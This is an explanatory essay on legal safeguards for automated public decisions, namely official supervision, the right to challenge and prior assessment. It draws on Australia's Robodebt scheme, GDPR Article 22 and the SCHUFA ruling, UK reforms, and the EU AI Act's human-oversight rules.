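# Safeguards for automated public decisions: human supervision, the right to challenge, and assessment before use

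## What an automated public decision is, and what can go wrong with one

An automated decision system is software that makes a public decision about a person, or that produces a score, flag or recommendation that influences the decision. Governments use them to work out benefit payments, pick out suspected fraud, sort visa applications and estimate who is likely to stay unemployed. Many of these systems are old and fairly routine. In a chapter of Bednarz and Zalnieriute (2023), *Automated States*, the Australian welfare lawyer Terry Carney credits early digitisation with making his country's benefits offices much more efficient and preventing the worst errors as those offices lost staff and skills.

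Lawmakers and courts rely on three safeguards to keep these decisions lawful and correctable: an official who supervises the system, a way for the affected person to challenge the result, and an assessment of the system before the agency uses it.

### From data to letter

For example, a woman who receives an unemployment payment might also work shifts in a café. Every fortnight she reports her earnings to the benefits agency, which separately gets her employer's figures from the tax office. A rule or a model uses this data to produce a result, such as a payment amount or a score for how likely she is to have under-reported her earnings. If the result is a score, the agency needs a threshold, the score above which it will act. In the traditional arrangement, a public employee called the reviewing official then checks the result. The official may ring her, ask the café for payslips, or override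 the result, which means changing or rejecting it. Finally, the agency sends her a letter saying that her payment will fall or that she owes money.

Assessment should take place before the system handles its first case. It is the only safeguard that can examine the whole process at once, including whether the tax data suit the purpose, whether the rule matches the statute, where the threshold is set and how many staff will be available to check cases. Supervision applies to individual cases, after the system applies the threshold and before the letter is sent. It is useful only if the official has the competence, information, time and authority to change the outcome. This is usually called meaningful human involvement, and several legal systems now have tests for it. Challenge begins when the claimant receives the letter. She has to learn that there is a decision, understand its grounds,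 dispute it and get it corrected. Her practical ability to do all this is called contestability, and a letter without reasons weakens it.

### Rules, models and their errors

The part of the system that works out the decision can be a set of fixed rules written by people. For example, a rule might reduce a payment by a set number of cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above a threshold. The same facts always give the same result, so a mistake in a rule affects everyone in the same position. Anyone who has the rules and the data can redo the calculation by hand.

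To build a learned model, developers instead feed software many past cases with known outcomes. The software estimates which characteristics went with which outcome, and the agency applies those estimates to new people. Australia's Job Seeker Classification Instrument, which sorts unemployed people by their risk of staying unemployed, is a simple example. Its developers used logistic regression, which gives each characteristic a weight, adds the weights up and converts the total into a probability. The employment service in Flanders has a tool built with machine learning, which searches much larger data sets for patterns to try to improve accuracy. Carney concludes that such profiling does far better than random allocation but still misclassifies some people and doesn't explain why anyone belongs in a risk band. He cites a study of the Flemish tool in which jobseekers born abroad were 2.6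 times more likely to be wrongly placed in the high-risk group. Such a pattern can't be checked against a statute, so someone has to look for it in the results.

Systems also differ in how much of the decision process they take over. Some make the decision, some recommend one, and some only choose whom an official will investigate. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, reserves the term "automated decision-making" for software that effectively replaces human judgement, excluding software that merely aids it. This distinction is hard to apply in practice. Australian caseworkers have had little scope to override the band that the job-seeker instrument assigns, while their counterparts in Germany, Switzerland, Greece and Slovenia make the final decision and treat the profile as advice. Whether a score is a recommendation or a decision therefore depends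 a good deal on the office that receives it. Even a system that only selects people for investigation determines who has to answer the agency's questions.

An automated system can make two kinds of error. A false flag marks a person as suspect or ineligible when they have done nothing wrong or are entitled. A missed case is one that the system lets through despite a problem. Suppose 100,000 people receive a benefit and 2,000 of them get more than they should. Software flags 90 per cent of those 2,000 and only 5 per cent of everyone else. That makes 1,800 correct flags, 200 missed cases and 4,900 false flags. Nearly three in four of the people flagged are not overpaid, even though the software may sound accurate, because overpayments are rare. Raising the threshold for a flag would reduce false flags but increase missed cases, and lowering it would do the reverse. To reduce both, the agency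 needs better data or a better model.

The two errors also harm different parties. A false flag worries the person flagged and often costs them money. A missed overpayment costs the treasury money, and nobody complains about one, so an agency that wants to learn about the cases it missed has to check a random sample of the files it passed. The harm from a false flag depends on what follows from it. Carney argues that in job-seeker profiling, a wrong high-risk label does little harm if it leads to voluntary training, but a lot if it leads to compulsory work programmes backed by benefit cuts.

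### Why the state is held to more

Banks and insurers also score people, and they make the same two kinds of error. But a customer turned down by one bank can try another, while someone refused a benefit has no other welfare office to apply to. A company may use rules of thumb unless a law forbids them, whereas a public authority needs legal power for what it does and, in many legal systems, must give reasons. The authority can also collect debts in ways an ordinary creditor cannot, by deducting money from next month's benefit or a tax refund.

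In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Australian federal judge Murphy (2021) called it fundamental that a debt have a proper basis in law before the state asserts it against a citizen. Many people on benefits are poorly equipped to question a demand, he added, and the government has far more money, staff and information than they do, so it has to get the law right before it sends one. The case was a class action over a scheme that had failed to do this for four years.

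### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a debt-recovery programme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The department had already been matching tax records against benefit records before the scheme. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), itselected about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer then read each file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, required the employer to supply detailed pay information. The department used the data match to choose whom to investigate, and an official decided whether the recipient owed a debt.

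Under Robodebt, the data match itself produced the debt. Australian law requires a recipient's income to be tested fortnight by fortnight, but employers' tax returns gave a total for a longer period, often the whole financial year. The software divided that total evenly across the fortnights and treated each share as the person's income for that fortnight.

Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, then stops working, claims a benefit and truthfully reports no income for the remaining 13. Her employer's return shows A$13,000 for the year. The software spreads this over 26 fortnights, giving A$500 in each, including those in which she earned nothing. Suppose also that the income test (the figures are invented) lets her earn A$150 a fortnight and then cuts her benefit by 50 cents for every further dollar. The software calculates an overpayment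 of A$175 a fortnight, or A$2,275 in all, and the department adds its standard 10 per cent penalty, although she owes nothing. Peter Whiteford, who studied the averaging for the Royal Commission, noted in Austaxpolicy that students were particularly exposed because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

The savings depended on keeping officials out of the process. The department wrote to recipients, telling them to explain the discrepancy online. It averaged the annual figure if they did not reply, if their explanation fell short, or if they confirmed that the figure was right, which it often was. Staff designing the letters left off the compliance division's telephone number so that people would have to use the website. Because an officer no longer had to open each file, the department could handle far more cases. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 letters a week, about as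 many as the files it used to review in a year.

This also reversed the burden of proof. Officials had previously needed evidence that a debt existed, but now recipients had to show that it did not. They had to do this for periods up to five years back, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business, and some of the department's letters went to old addresses. Only about 40 per cent of people had made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department had good reason to expect that most people would not respond and that it would average their income instead. By late January 2017 it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who went through the online system. The debt notices did not explain the calculation.

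In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that payments under the statute depended on actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not be consistent with it. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 repeated that the plan would need legislation. By 3 March, the version prepared for Cabinet described legislation as unnecessary and did not mention averaging, and Cabinet approved it. In 2017 an in-house lawyer gave an opinion supporting averaging "as a last resort", citing no statute or case. A private law firm reached the opposite view in a draft of August 2018, but the department never had it finalised. The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, did not confirm until September 2019 that averaged tax data alone could not prove a debt. The government conceded a test case and stopped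 raising debts on that basis in November 2019, almost five years after the first warning.

Recipients who challenged their debts often won, but this did little to stop the department from using averaging. They could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could remake government decisions. By Murphy's count, the tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 cases by the end of May 2017. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, reports 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned averaging and around 114 that accepted it. Carney, then a tribunal member, wrote one of the 431. In March 2017 he put questions of law to the department and invited it to the hearing, but it left two of the questions unanswered and did not attend. He held that averaging was unlawful. The department corrected individual debts as the tribunal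 directed but kept averaging everyone else's income, on the grounds that not every tribunal member agreed.

It could do so because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions and the department never appealed one. An appeal would have led to a public ruling. In May 2018 an internal recommendation advised against appealing because it would put the method "squarely into the public arena". The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, was not an obstacle either. The Ombudsman had reported in April 2017 that the debts the system raised were accurate given the information available.

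According to Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. Carney gives a higher count of 794,000 debts against 526,000 people. All of these debts lacked a lawful basis, but not all of them were false flags. Some recipients had been overpaid, and in some cases a recalculation from proper evidence equalled or exceeded the amount the department had collected.

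The government promised to refund what it had collected and cancel the remaining debts, and it agreed to pay a further A$112 million to settle the class action. Murphy approved that settlement in June 2021, and the payments went out in 2022. He saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then brought to light thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Group members relied on these to seek to reopen the case and allege misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that requires knowledge of, or reckless indifference to, illegality. The government signed a second settlement in September 2025, and Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. It is worth up to A$548.5 million on top of the first, made up of A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60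 million for administration. Claimants can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, depending on their category, or ask for an individual assessment. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives October 2026 to March 2027 as the dates for the fixed payments and mid-2028 for the first individually assessed ones. Carney puts the total, with refunds and cancelled debts, at A$2.4 billion. Ministers had expected the budget package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

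The settlement did not determine whether any individual was guilty. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reported that two of the six people referred by the Royal Commission had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and the other four had not. One of the two had intentionally misled officials during work on the 2015 Cabinet submission, and the other had misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

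Carney thinks it a stretch to call Robodebt automated decision-making, since it was an existing data match with the human investigation removed. The arithmetic was long division. Paul Henman, a scholar whom Carney follows on this, ranks systems by risk, from those that recognise patterns, through those that sort people, to those that predict behaviour, which he ranks as the riskiest. Robodebt made no predictions. But the software increased the scale of the harm. Officials applying the same unlawful rule by hand, at 20,000 files a year, would have reached far fewer people, and an officer who telephoned the student in the example would have learned within minutes that she had stopped work in December.

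The Royal Commission wanted a legal framework with clear routes to review, plain-language notice that automation is in use, published rules and algorithms, and a body with power to audit such systems. People who have studied Robodebt and similar failures, such as Michigan's automated fraud findings against unemployment claimants, disagree about which remedy to rely on most. Some say a responsible official must make the decision, with real power to depart from the system's output. Others say the affected person must be able to find out about the decision, see its grounds and get it changed. A third group would require the agency to justify the system before using it on anyone's case. Some critics think the burdens of these safeguards outweigh their benefits and would have governments automate more freely, since officials are slow and inconsistent and make plenty of mistakes themselves. Others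 think governments should not automate some decisions at all, whatever the safeguards.

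## The view that a responsible official must decide

The case for having an official decide is that a person can respond to facts nobody planned for, show mercy, hear the claimant out and answer for the result. People can accept this argument without thinking that officials are more accurate than software. A model may well predict who has under-reported earnings more accurately than a tired caseworker, and only experiments can show how often officials catch a system's mistakes.

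### Why a person

Software works with the data its developers chose to give it, so it can miss things an official would notice. A fraud system may flag a huge sum that an official would recognise at once as a misplaced comma, or treat a blank address as suspicious when the person has a protected address. Both examples come from *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the March consultation draft of guidance that the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, finished in July. Developers can add a rule for each such case once they know about it, so the official's advantage shrinks as a system matures, but new cases keep turning up and the advantage doesn't disappear.

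The law also requires judgement in some decisions. Statutes use phrases like "reasonable excuse" or "severe hardship" because legislators couldn't list every situation in advance, so someone has to decide whether a particular claimant's excuse is reasonable. An official may also show mercy when the system has made no mistake. Suppose the café worker really did leave two shifts off her report, in the fortnight her father died. The debt is real and the system was right to flag it, but an official with the power to waive small debts might waive this one. A more accurate system wouldn't replace that discretion, because there was no error to correct. The agency could write a bereavement rule, but the next claimant may have a hardship that no rule covers.

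The argument from dignity is harder to define. The claim is that someone about to lose her income should be able to speak to a person who can understand her and might change the outcome because of what she says. This matters mostly when the decision goes against the person, since few people whose claims are approved in seconds would rather have waited for an interview. It also depends on the official listening, because one who approves a decision without looking into her case gives her no more than the software did.

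The last reason is accountability. A manager, a tribunal or an inquiry can ask the official who signed a decision to explain it. Many Robodebt debts had no such official. But agencies can also make the supervising official a scapegoat for a badly designed system, as the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Blaming the official is fair only if he had the means to decide otherwise.

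One drawback of requiring an official to decide is that officials have prejudices, and different officials may give different answers to two claimants with the same facts. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concedes that people may have biases an algorithm lacks and often can't explain their judgements as clearly as a calculation. The argument for an official is therefore strong where the statute leaves room for judgement, and fairly weak where the task is to add up payslips. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, similarly argue that human intervention does not solve every problem, but that regulators should understand it better and build it in properly.

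### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The main legal expression of this view is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article covers fixed rules as well as learned models, so it could apply to simple arithmetic like that used in Robodebt.

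The leading judgment is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. The court held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody complains. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. A benefits agency will normally need legal authorisation, because it has no contract with claimants and consent is hardly free when the person needs the money.

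A law that authorises automated decisions must contain safeguards. Article 22 grants the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision, but only for decisions based on a contract or consent. The CJEU has held that the authorising law must provide at least the same rights. The law must also require sound statistical methods, correction of errors and measures against discrimination. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

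An agency can avoid all of this if its decisions are not "solely" automated. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's public sector, accordingly treats human review both as a legal test of whether a decision is solely automated and as a compliance task in its own right. The test gives agencies a reason to add an official in name only. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca) called the result "quasi-automation", in which somebody looks at the output for three to five seconds and the organisation then describes the decision as human. European regulators warn in joint guidelines, quoted by Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement".

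The SCHUFA case showed that even a real human decision at the end may not be enough. A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only informed lenders, who made the actual decisions.

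The CJEU held that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and its effects are legal or similarly significant. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The effect was significant because, on the German court's findings, banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. The CJEU concluded that a score that plays a "determining role" in this way is itself an automated decision, even though someone else makes the final decision. Otherwise, it reasoned, the credit agency would owe the applicant no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

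It is not settled how far this applies to government. A benefits agency that calculates its own scores already holds the information, so the court's worry about two organisations each holding the other responsible matters less. But the idea of a determining role fits such an agency well. According to DataGuidance's *HmbBfDI discusses impact of CJEU's credit scoring decision on AI*, Hamburg's data protection commissioner took a broad view on the day of the judgment, comparing credit agencies with AI systems that prepare decisions for others. An agency unsure of its position should look at what happens to people with bad scores. If nearly all of them lose their payments, it would be hard to argue that officials are making the decisions.

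Choosing whom to investigate raises the same issue at an earlier stage. In advice on Article 22, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that public bodies may select people by risk without a specific law. They must first examine and address the risk of discrimination, repeat that examination periodically, and have an official meaningfully assess the people selected. In an August 2025 letter to the Dutch tax administration (Belastingdienst), Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) also listed the condition that selection must not automatically bring other significant consequences. In its reply, the Belastingdienst acknowledged the regulator's concern that officials were not always meaningfully involved after a selection, or that the agency could not yet show that they had been. An agency that relies on human involvement as a safeguard therefore needs records of what its officials did.

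### Britain moves the official to after the decision

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

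Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. If a significant decision is solely automated, the agency must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The agency no longer needs a special law to make such a decision unless it uses sensitive data, in which case Article 22B requires either explicit consent or a contractual or legal basis combined with a substantial public interest. Many disability benefits would come under this stricter rule, since the agency can't assess them without health data.

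The Information Commissioner's Office's draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), distinguishes human involvement from human intervention. Human involvement happens while the organisation is making the decision and determines whether the rules on automated decision-making apply. Human intervention is a review afterwards, at the person's request. The reviewer should be trained to understand the system's limits, have all the data it used and any new evidence from the person, and have the authority to change the result. The organisation should keep a record of the review and watch for patterns, since frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system. Spot checks don't satisfy this safeguard because the affected person doesn't request them. The organisation has one month to respond, or three in complex cases.

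For many decisions, UK law no longer requires an official to be involved before the letter goes out, but it guarantees one to people who ask. That is a much weaker protection for people who don't respond to letters, as Robodebt showed. A minister may also make regulations under Article 22D, with Parliament's approval, declaring that a particular kind of check does or does not count as meaningful.

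The Act sets an even lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if no human being has "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the outcome. A decision would apparently fall outside this definition if someone had the power to veto it, even if they didn't use it.

### Five abilities under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act deals with supervision more directly. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems, including many that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. The provider is whoever develops the system and puts it on the market or into service. Under the official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a form that lets the people who oversee it do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

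Officials who supervise a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, and to monitor it for anomalies. A benefits official would need to know, for example, that a model performs badly on people with several employers. Officials must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an output because a system produced it. They must be able to interpret the output correctly, and not read a score of 0.8 as an 80 per cent chance of fraud if it is a ranking. They must be free to disregard, override or reverse an output, or not use the system in a given case. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

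Article 26(2) requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An agency that builds its own model also has the provider's duties. But the AI Act covers only AI systems, and its definition is not meant to include software that only executes rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging would therefore probably have fallen outside the Act, although within Article 22 of the GDPR.

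The five abilities are difficult to verify. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, criticise how the Act divides responsibility for automation bias. It makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, although the system's design and the context of its use are among the causes. A warning on the screen does little for an official who has too many files to review in the time available. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) identifies a more basic difficulty, that of defining when oversight is effective. It also notes that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have similar but less specific requirements for human involvement.

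### Approving, monitoring and reviewing

Human involvement can mean at least three jobs. An official may approve each case before anything happens, monitor a running system and step in when something looks wrong, or review its overall results every month. People often call all of these "human in the loop". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object that the phrase reassures the public but tells it nothing. They would rather know who is involved, what that person can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect.

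Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort the jobs by what happens if the official does nothing. The official is a gate if no letter leaves until he approves it, and a switch if each letter leaves unless he stops it. Although his absence through illness would stop every letter in the first case and none in the second, a well-known scale of automation treats the two as neighbouring steps. The computer acts on approval at level five and allows a limited time for a veto at level six.

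The timing of a switch also matters. An official who monitors cases as they come through can still protect the person concerned. One who reads last month's figures can only change how the system treats people in future, for example by raising the threshold for a flag. A weekly check counts as live monitoring if the agency holds its letters until then, because the official can still stop them. Officials can also exercise control in advance by setting limits on what the system may do and revising them in light of the results. A benefits agency might, for example, forbid its system to suspend payments to any household with children.

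From this, Baum and Laux argue that an official can be part of every decision and still provide no oversight. They define an overseer as someone prepared for the role and in a position to monitor the system and intervene, so as to substantially reduce the risks it creates. Requiring an official to click "approve" on each decision doesn't by itself enable him to recognise a bad one. If he approves everything, claimants get the same results they would have got without him. A supervisor whose approval isn't needed for any individual decision might still notice that the system is flagging students every January and have it stopped. Baum and Laux conclude that an official who must approve each decision can be enough to satisfy the wording of Article 22, while Article 14 requires someone who is able to intervene effectively.

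Part of this is true by definition, since they define an overseer as someone outside the normal chain of decision. An official who approves each case after properly reading the file is providing oversight in the ordinary sense, and they accept that one person can both decide and oversee. The two laws also differ less in practice than on paper, because regulators already refuse to count rubber-stamping as human involvement under Article 22. But there is a real gap in relying on caseworkers alone, because a caseworker who corrects every false flag still leaves the threshold unchanged. Similarly, the tribunal members who rejected Robodebt debts one at a time did not change how the debts were calculated.

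Someone who both runs a process every day and supervises it may also lose the distance needed to judge it, and after years of reading scores may come to assess claimants in much the same way as the model. Baum and Laux suggest making different people responsible for individual decisions, overall patterns and legal compliance. Where that isn't possible, they suggest that the system show officials where their judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

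### What the official needs

Two European documents describe how to put these requirements into practice. The EDPS paper of September 2025 concentrates on what makes oversight work and states that it offers no legal interpretation. It adopts four conditions from earlier research: the overseer must have a way to intervene, the relevant information, real freedom to depart from the output, and intentions that suit the role. The Dutch guidance lists questions for organisations under four headings: people, technology and design, process, and governance. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* confirms that the final version kept these headings. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), which announced the guidance, leaves open when an outcome counts as a "decision" and when it affects someone significantly.

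The official must see more than the system's answer. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of a risk score of 0.5, which is meaningless to an official who doesn't know what it is based on or how it compares with other scores. He should be able to check, correct and add to the input data, if necessary by contacting the person concerned. Presentation can also influence him, since a score in red suggests guilt and whatever he reads first tends to shape how he reads the rest. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and the EDPS therefore both suggest that he sometimes record his own view before seeing the system's output. The EDPS also wants the system to explain its outputs, though it cautions that a neat explanation can make people trust a wrong answer.

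The official needs to know roughly how the system reaches its results, how often it is wrong and which groups it flags more than others. The EDPS recommends showing officials real failures during training, because research has found that this can reduce automation bias. Where no one person understands both the benefit rules and the statistics, the Dutch authority suggests using a team.

Neither document sets a minimum time per case. A few seconds may be enough to confirm that a photograph shows a car, but not to decide whether a family loses its income. Daily quotas are a warning sign, and so are formal or informal penalties for departing from the output. Formal authority won't help much if staff know that the system logs every override and that they may have to justify it. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens would not punish officials for honest mistakes but would still let the organisation check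 the quality of their work. Management also affects officials' intentions. An official whose targets reward raising more debts has little reason to look for cases where there is no debt.

The agency then has to test whether the arrangement works. The simplest measure is the override rate, the share of outputs that officials reject, but the Dutch authority treats this only as a starting point. It also proposes "mystery shopping", in which the agency plants false data or wrong outputs to see whether officials catch them. Airports do something similar when they project fictional weapons onto X-ray images. Another method is to mix randomly chosen people in with the flagged ones, so that officials can't assume everyone they review is a suspect. Too much monitoring, however, can make officials more reluctant to question the system openly.

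For the most serious decisions, the EDPS suggests a second official, who can either review the first one's conclusion or, to avoid being anchored to it, reach his own without seeing it. For very large systems, it accepts that agencies may only be able to check samples, but it has substantial reservations, because the harm may already have happened by the time anyone checks, and people outside the sample get no check at all. It also recommends regular external audits of both the software and the officials' working conditions.

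### One official, two arrangements

The system described earlier flags 6,700 of 100,000 benefit recipients, 4,900 of them wrongly. An official at the agency gets 150 of these cases in a working day of seven and a half hours, which leaves him three minutes for each. His screen shows a name, the score 0.82 in red, and two buttons marked "suspend" and "clear". He can suspend someone with one click, but to clear someone he must write a justification, which goes to his manager. He has noticed that colleagues who clear many people get called in about it.

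The café worker on the list has reported her earnings correctly. Another person with the same score, 0.82, has hidden a second job. The screen shows no difference between them, so the official can only follow the score or guess. Suppose he and his colleagues override 5 per cent of flags, or 335 cases. Even if every override is right, 4,565 people lose their payments by mistake. Careful officials would have rejected about 73 per cent of the flags, but managers might take the low override rate as proof that the system is reliable. The agency could have estimated the share of wrong flags by fully investigating a random sample.

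With 12 cases a day, the same official has about 37 minutes for each. He opens the file first and compares the café worker's fortnightly reports with her employer's figures. He notes that the gap looks like a difference in pay periods, and only then sees the score and the factors behind it. He rings the café, gets the payslips and clears her, writing two lines of reasons and needing no manager's approval. Her payment continues in the meantime. If she really had missed those two shifts, he could have considered whether the law allowed him to waive the debt.

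| Legal test | Score without reasons | File, reasons, time and authority |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Solely automated, so lawful only with an exception, normally a law containing safeguards | Not solely automated, provided the official's findings settle the case |
| UK Article 22A | No meaningful involvement, so the agency must provide the four safeguards and meet a further condition for sensitive data | Meaningful involvement |
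| AI Act Article 14 | Probably fails, since the official can't interpret the score | Passes for individual cases, but someone must also be able to stop the system |
| AI Act Article 26(2) | Fails on authority and support | Passes if the official has the necessary training |

The first arrangement can still be legal under data protection law, but the agency must justify the process as if the official weren't there. The second passes only as long as the agency keeps to it. If the caseload rises again, or officials start suspending nearly everyone with a high score, the score again plays the determining role it played in SCHUFA. Suspending payments at the moment of selection would also break the condition that the Dutch authority set for the tax administration, even if someone read the file carefully later.

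One official needs about 45 working days to clear the 6,700 flags in the first arrangement and about 560, or roughly two and a half years, in the second. That is modest for a system covering 100,000 people, but agencies often buy such software to save staff time.

Oddly, the café worker also loses specific legal rights under the better arrangement. Because an official has really decided her case, it falls outside Article 22 and its UK replacement, so she cannot use their rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. If the official gets it wrong, she has to rely on the ordinary routes for challenging a benefits decision.

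## The view that the affected person must be able to challenge the decision

Some reformers think the café worker's means of challenging the decision matter more than the official who made it. She knows things the agency doesn't, such as that the café pays two weeks in arrears or that someone with a similar name works there. A conscientious official might find this out by ringing her, but he would have to guess what to ask. If she can see the agency's figures, she may well spot the mistake herself.

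Another argument is that an agency has arbitrary power over a person if it can cut her income without having to answer her objections, even if it is nearly always right. This argument would still hold if decisions became much more accurate, whereas the argument based on her knowledge would weaken as the agency's data improved. The argument about power also supports a hearing for people who turn out to owe the money.

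In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American law professor Citron added a reason specific to software. American law has one procedure for deciding a person's case, which includes a hearing, and another for making general rules, which includes public comment. Programmers who turn a statute into code often change its meaning, so they make rules that nobody outside the project has seen. Colorado's benefits software had caseworkers ask food-stamp applicants whether they were beggars, although neither federal nor state policy called for the question. It also applied income and asset limits to breast cancer patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, in breach of federal and state law. Someone who challenges the decision in her own case may be the first outsider to find such a rule.

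*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) observes that American proposals mostly concern the system as a whole, and argues that individuals should also have a right to contest decisions. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) makes 17 recommendations for government, drawn up after a workshop with officials, technology companies, academics and advocates. The recommendations cover simple software as well as machine learning. They also cover systems that only advise an official, since a score can settle the outcome in practice, as it did in the SCHUFA case.

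### The parts of a challenge

People can't challenge a decision they don't know about. Citron found that benefit systems in California and Texas had ended people's payments without telling them beforehand. Landau and colleagues want agencies to notify each person whose case a system helped to decide, and to notify the public before choosing to automate. Public notice gives advocates a chance to object to a bad design before it affects thousands of people.

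The Australian Government's *Contestability* advises agencies to tell people when an AI system "materially influenced" an action that has a legal or significant effect on them. This includes cases where software completes the first two steps and an official completes the third, and cases where an official merely considers the system's recommendation. The notice should state briefly and in plain language that the system influenced the action, what review rights are available and how to use them. An agency may give the notice with the decision or earlier, for example on the application form.

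The Australian threshold is much lower than that of Article 22 of the GDPR, because notice is still needed when an official makes the real decision. But the guidance is not legislation and covers only AI, so Robodebt, which used simple division, might well fall outside it. The Attorney-General's Department is working on a law for automated decisions generally, in response to the Royal Commission.

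The person then needs reasons specific enough to use. Being told "Your income exceeds the limit" doesn't help her if she can't tell which fortnight, employer or limit the agency means. Citron cites *Vargas v. Trainor*, in which a federal appeals court held that a notice violated the Constitution because it did not explain to benefit recipients why their payments were falling. The omission was worse because people tend to assume that a government agency is correct. Landau and colleagues would also have the notice explain what she must present to contest the decision.

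An agency can give only the reasons it has recorded. Citron would therefore require every system to keep an audit trail that records the facts it used, who entered them, and which rule it applied at each step. The systems in Colorado and Texas kept no audit trail, so no one could review the facts and law behind their decisions.

The affected person also needs access to her own data, because even a lawful rule gives the wrong answer if the agency applies it to somebody else's earnings. The agency should also be able to rerun her case and get the same result, which Landau and colleagues treat as essential. If it updates its model every month and deletes the old version, it can't show her in September how it decided her case in May.

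A person still needs income while she challenges a decision. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required welfare agencies to hold a hearing before they stop someone's payments, where the recipient can present evidence and cross-examine witnesses. If the agency in the earlier example keeps paying all 6,700 people it has flagged, it continues to overpay 1,800 of them for a while but may recover much of that later. If it stops paying at once, 4,900 people who did nothing wrong lose their income, and repaying them later doesn't reverse any evictions that happened in the meantime.

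A human should then reconsider the case, and the affected person must be free to raise matters the software ignored. Landau and colleagues give the example of a statute that offers treatment where there is "medical necessity". If the software tests for five signs of necessity, the patient must still be able to prove necessity by a sixth. Citron worries that the officials who conduct hearings trust computers too much. Courts will usually disqualify these officials for a personal connection to one of the parties, but not for excessive faith in software. She proposes training them about automation bias and requiring them to explain in detail how far they relied on the system's output.

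The official who reconsiders the decision still works for the agency and will normally follow its reading of the law, so the affected person needs an appeal to someone outside the agency. Under the Australian guidance, using AI should not reduce anyone's existing rights of review, and each agency should have someone who can answer a court's or tribunal's questions about the system.

If she wins, the agency should restore her payments and refund what it took. It should also correct the record that caused the flag, or next year's data match may produce the same letter.

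Finally, the agency should look for the same mistake in other people's cases, a step missing from Robodebt. Landau and colleagues want agencies to monitor how many challenges they receive and what these are about, and to be prepared to redesign or abandon a system that attracts too many. Challenges are valuable because agencies otherwise tend to study only one kind of error. Citron notes that officials would probably investigate if a terrorist got past the American no-fly list, but not if the list stopped a four-year-old.

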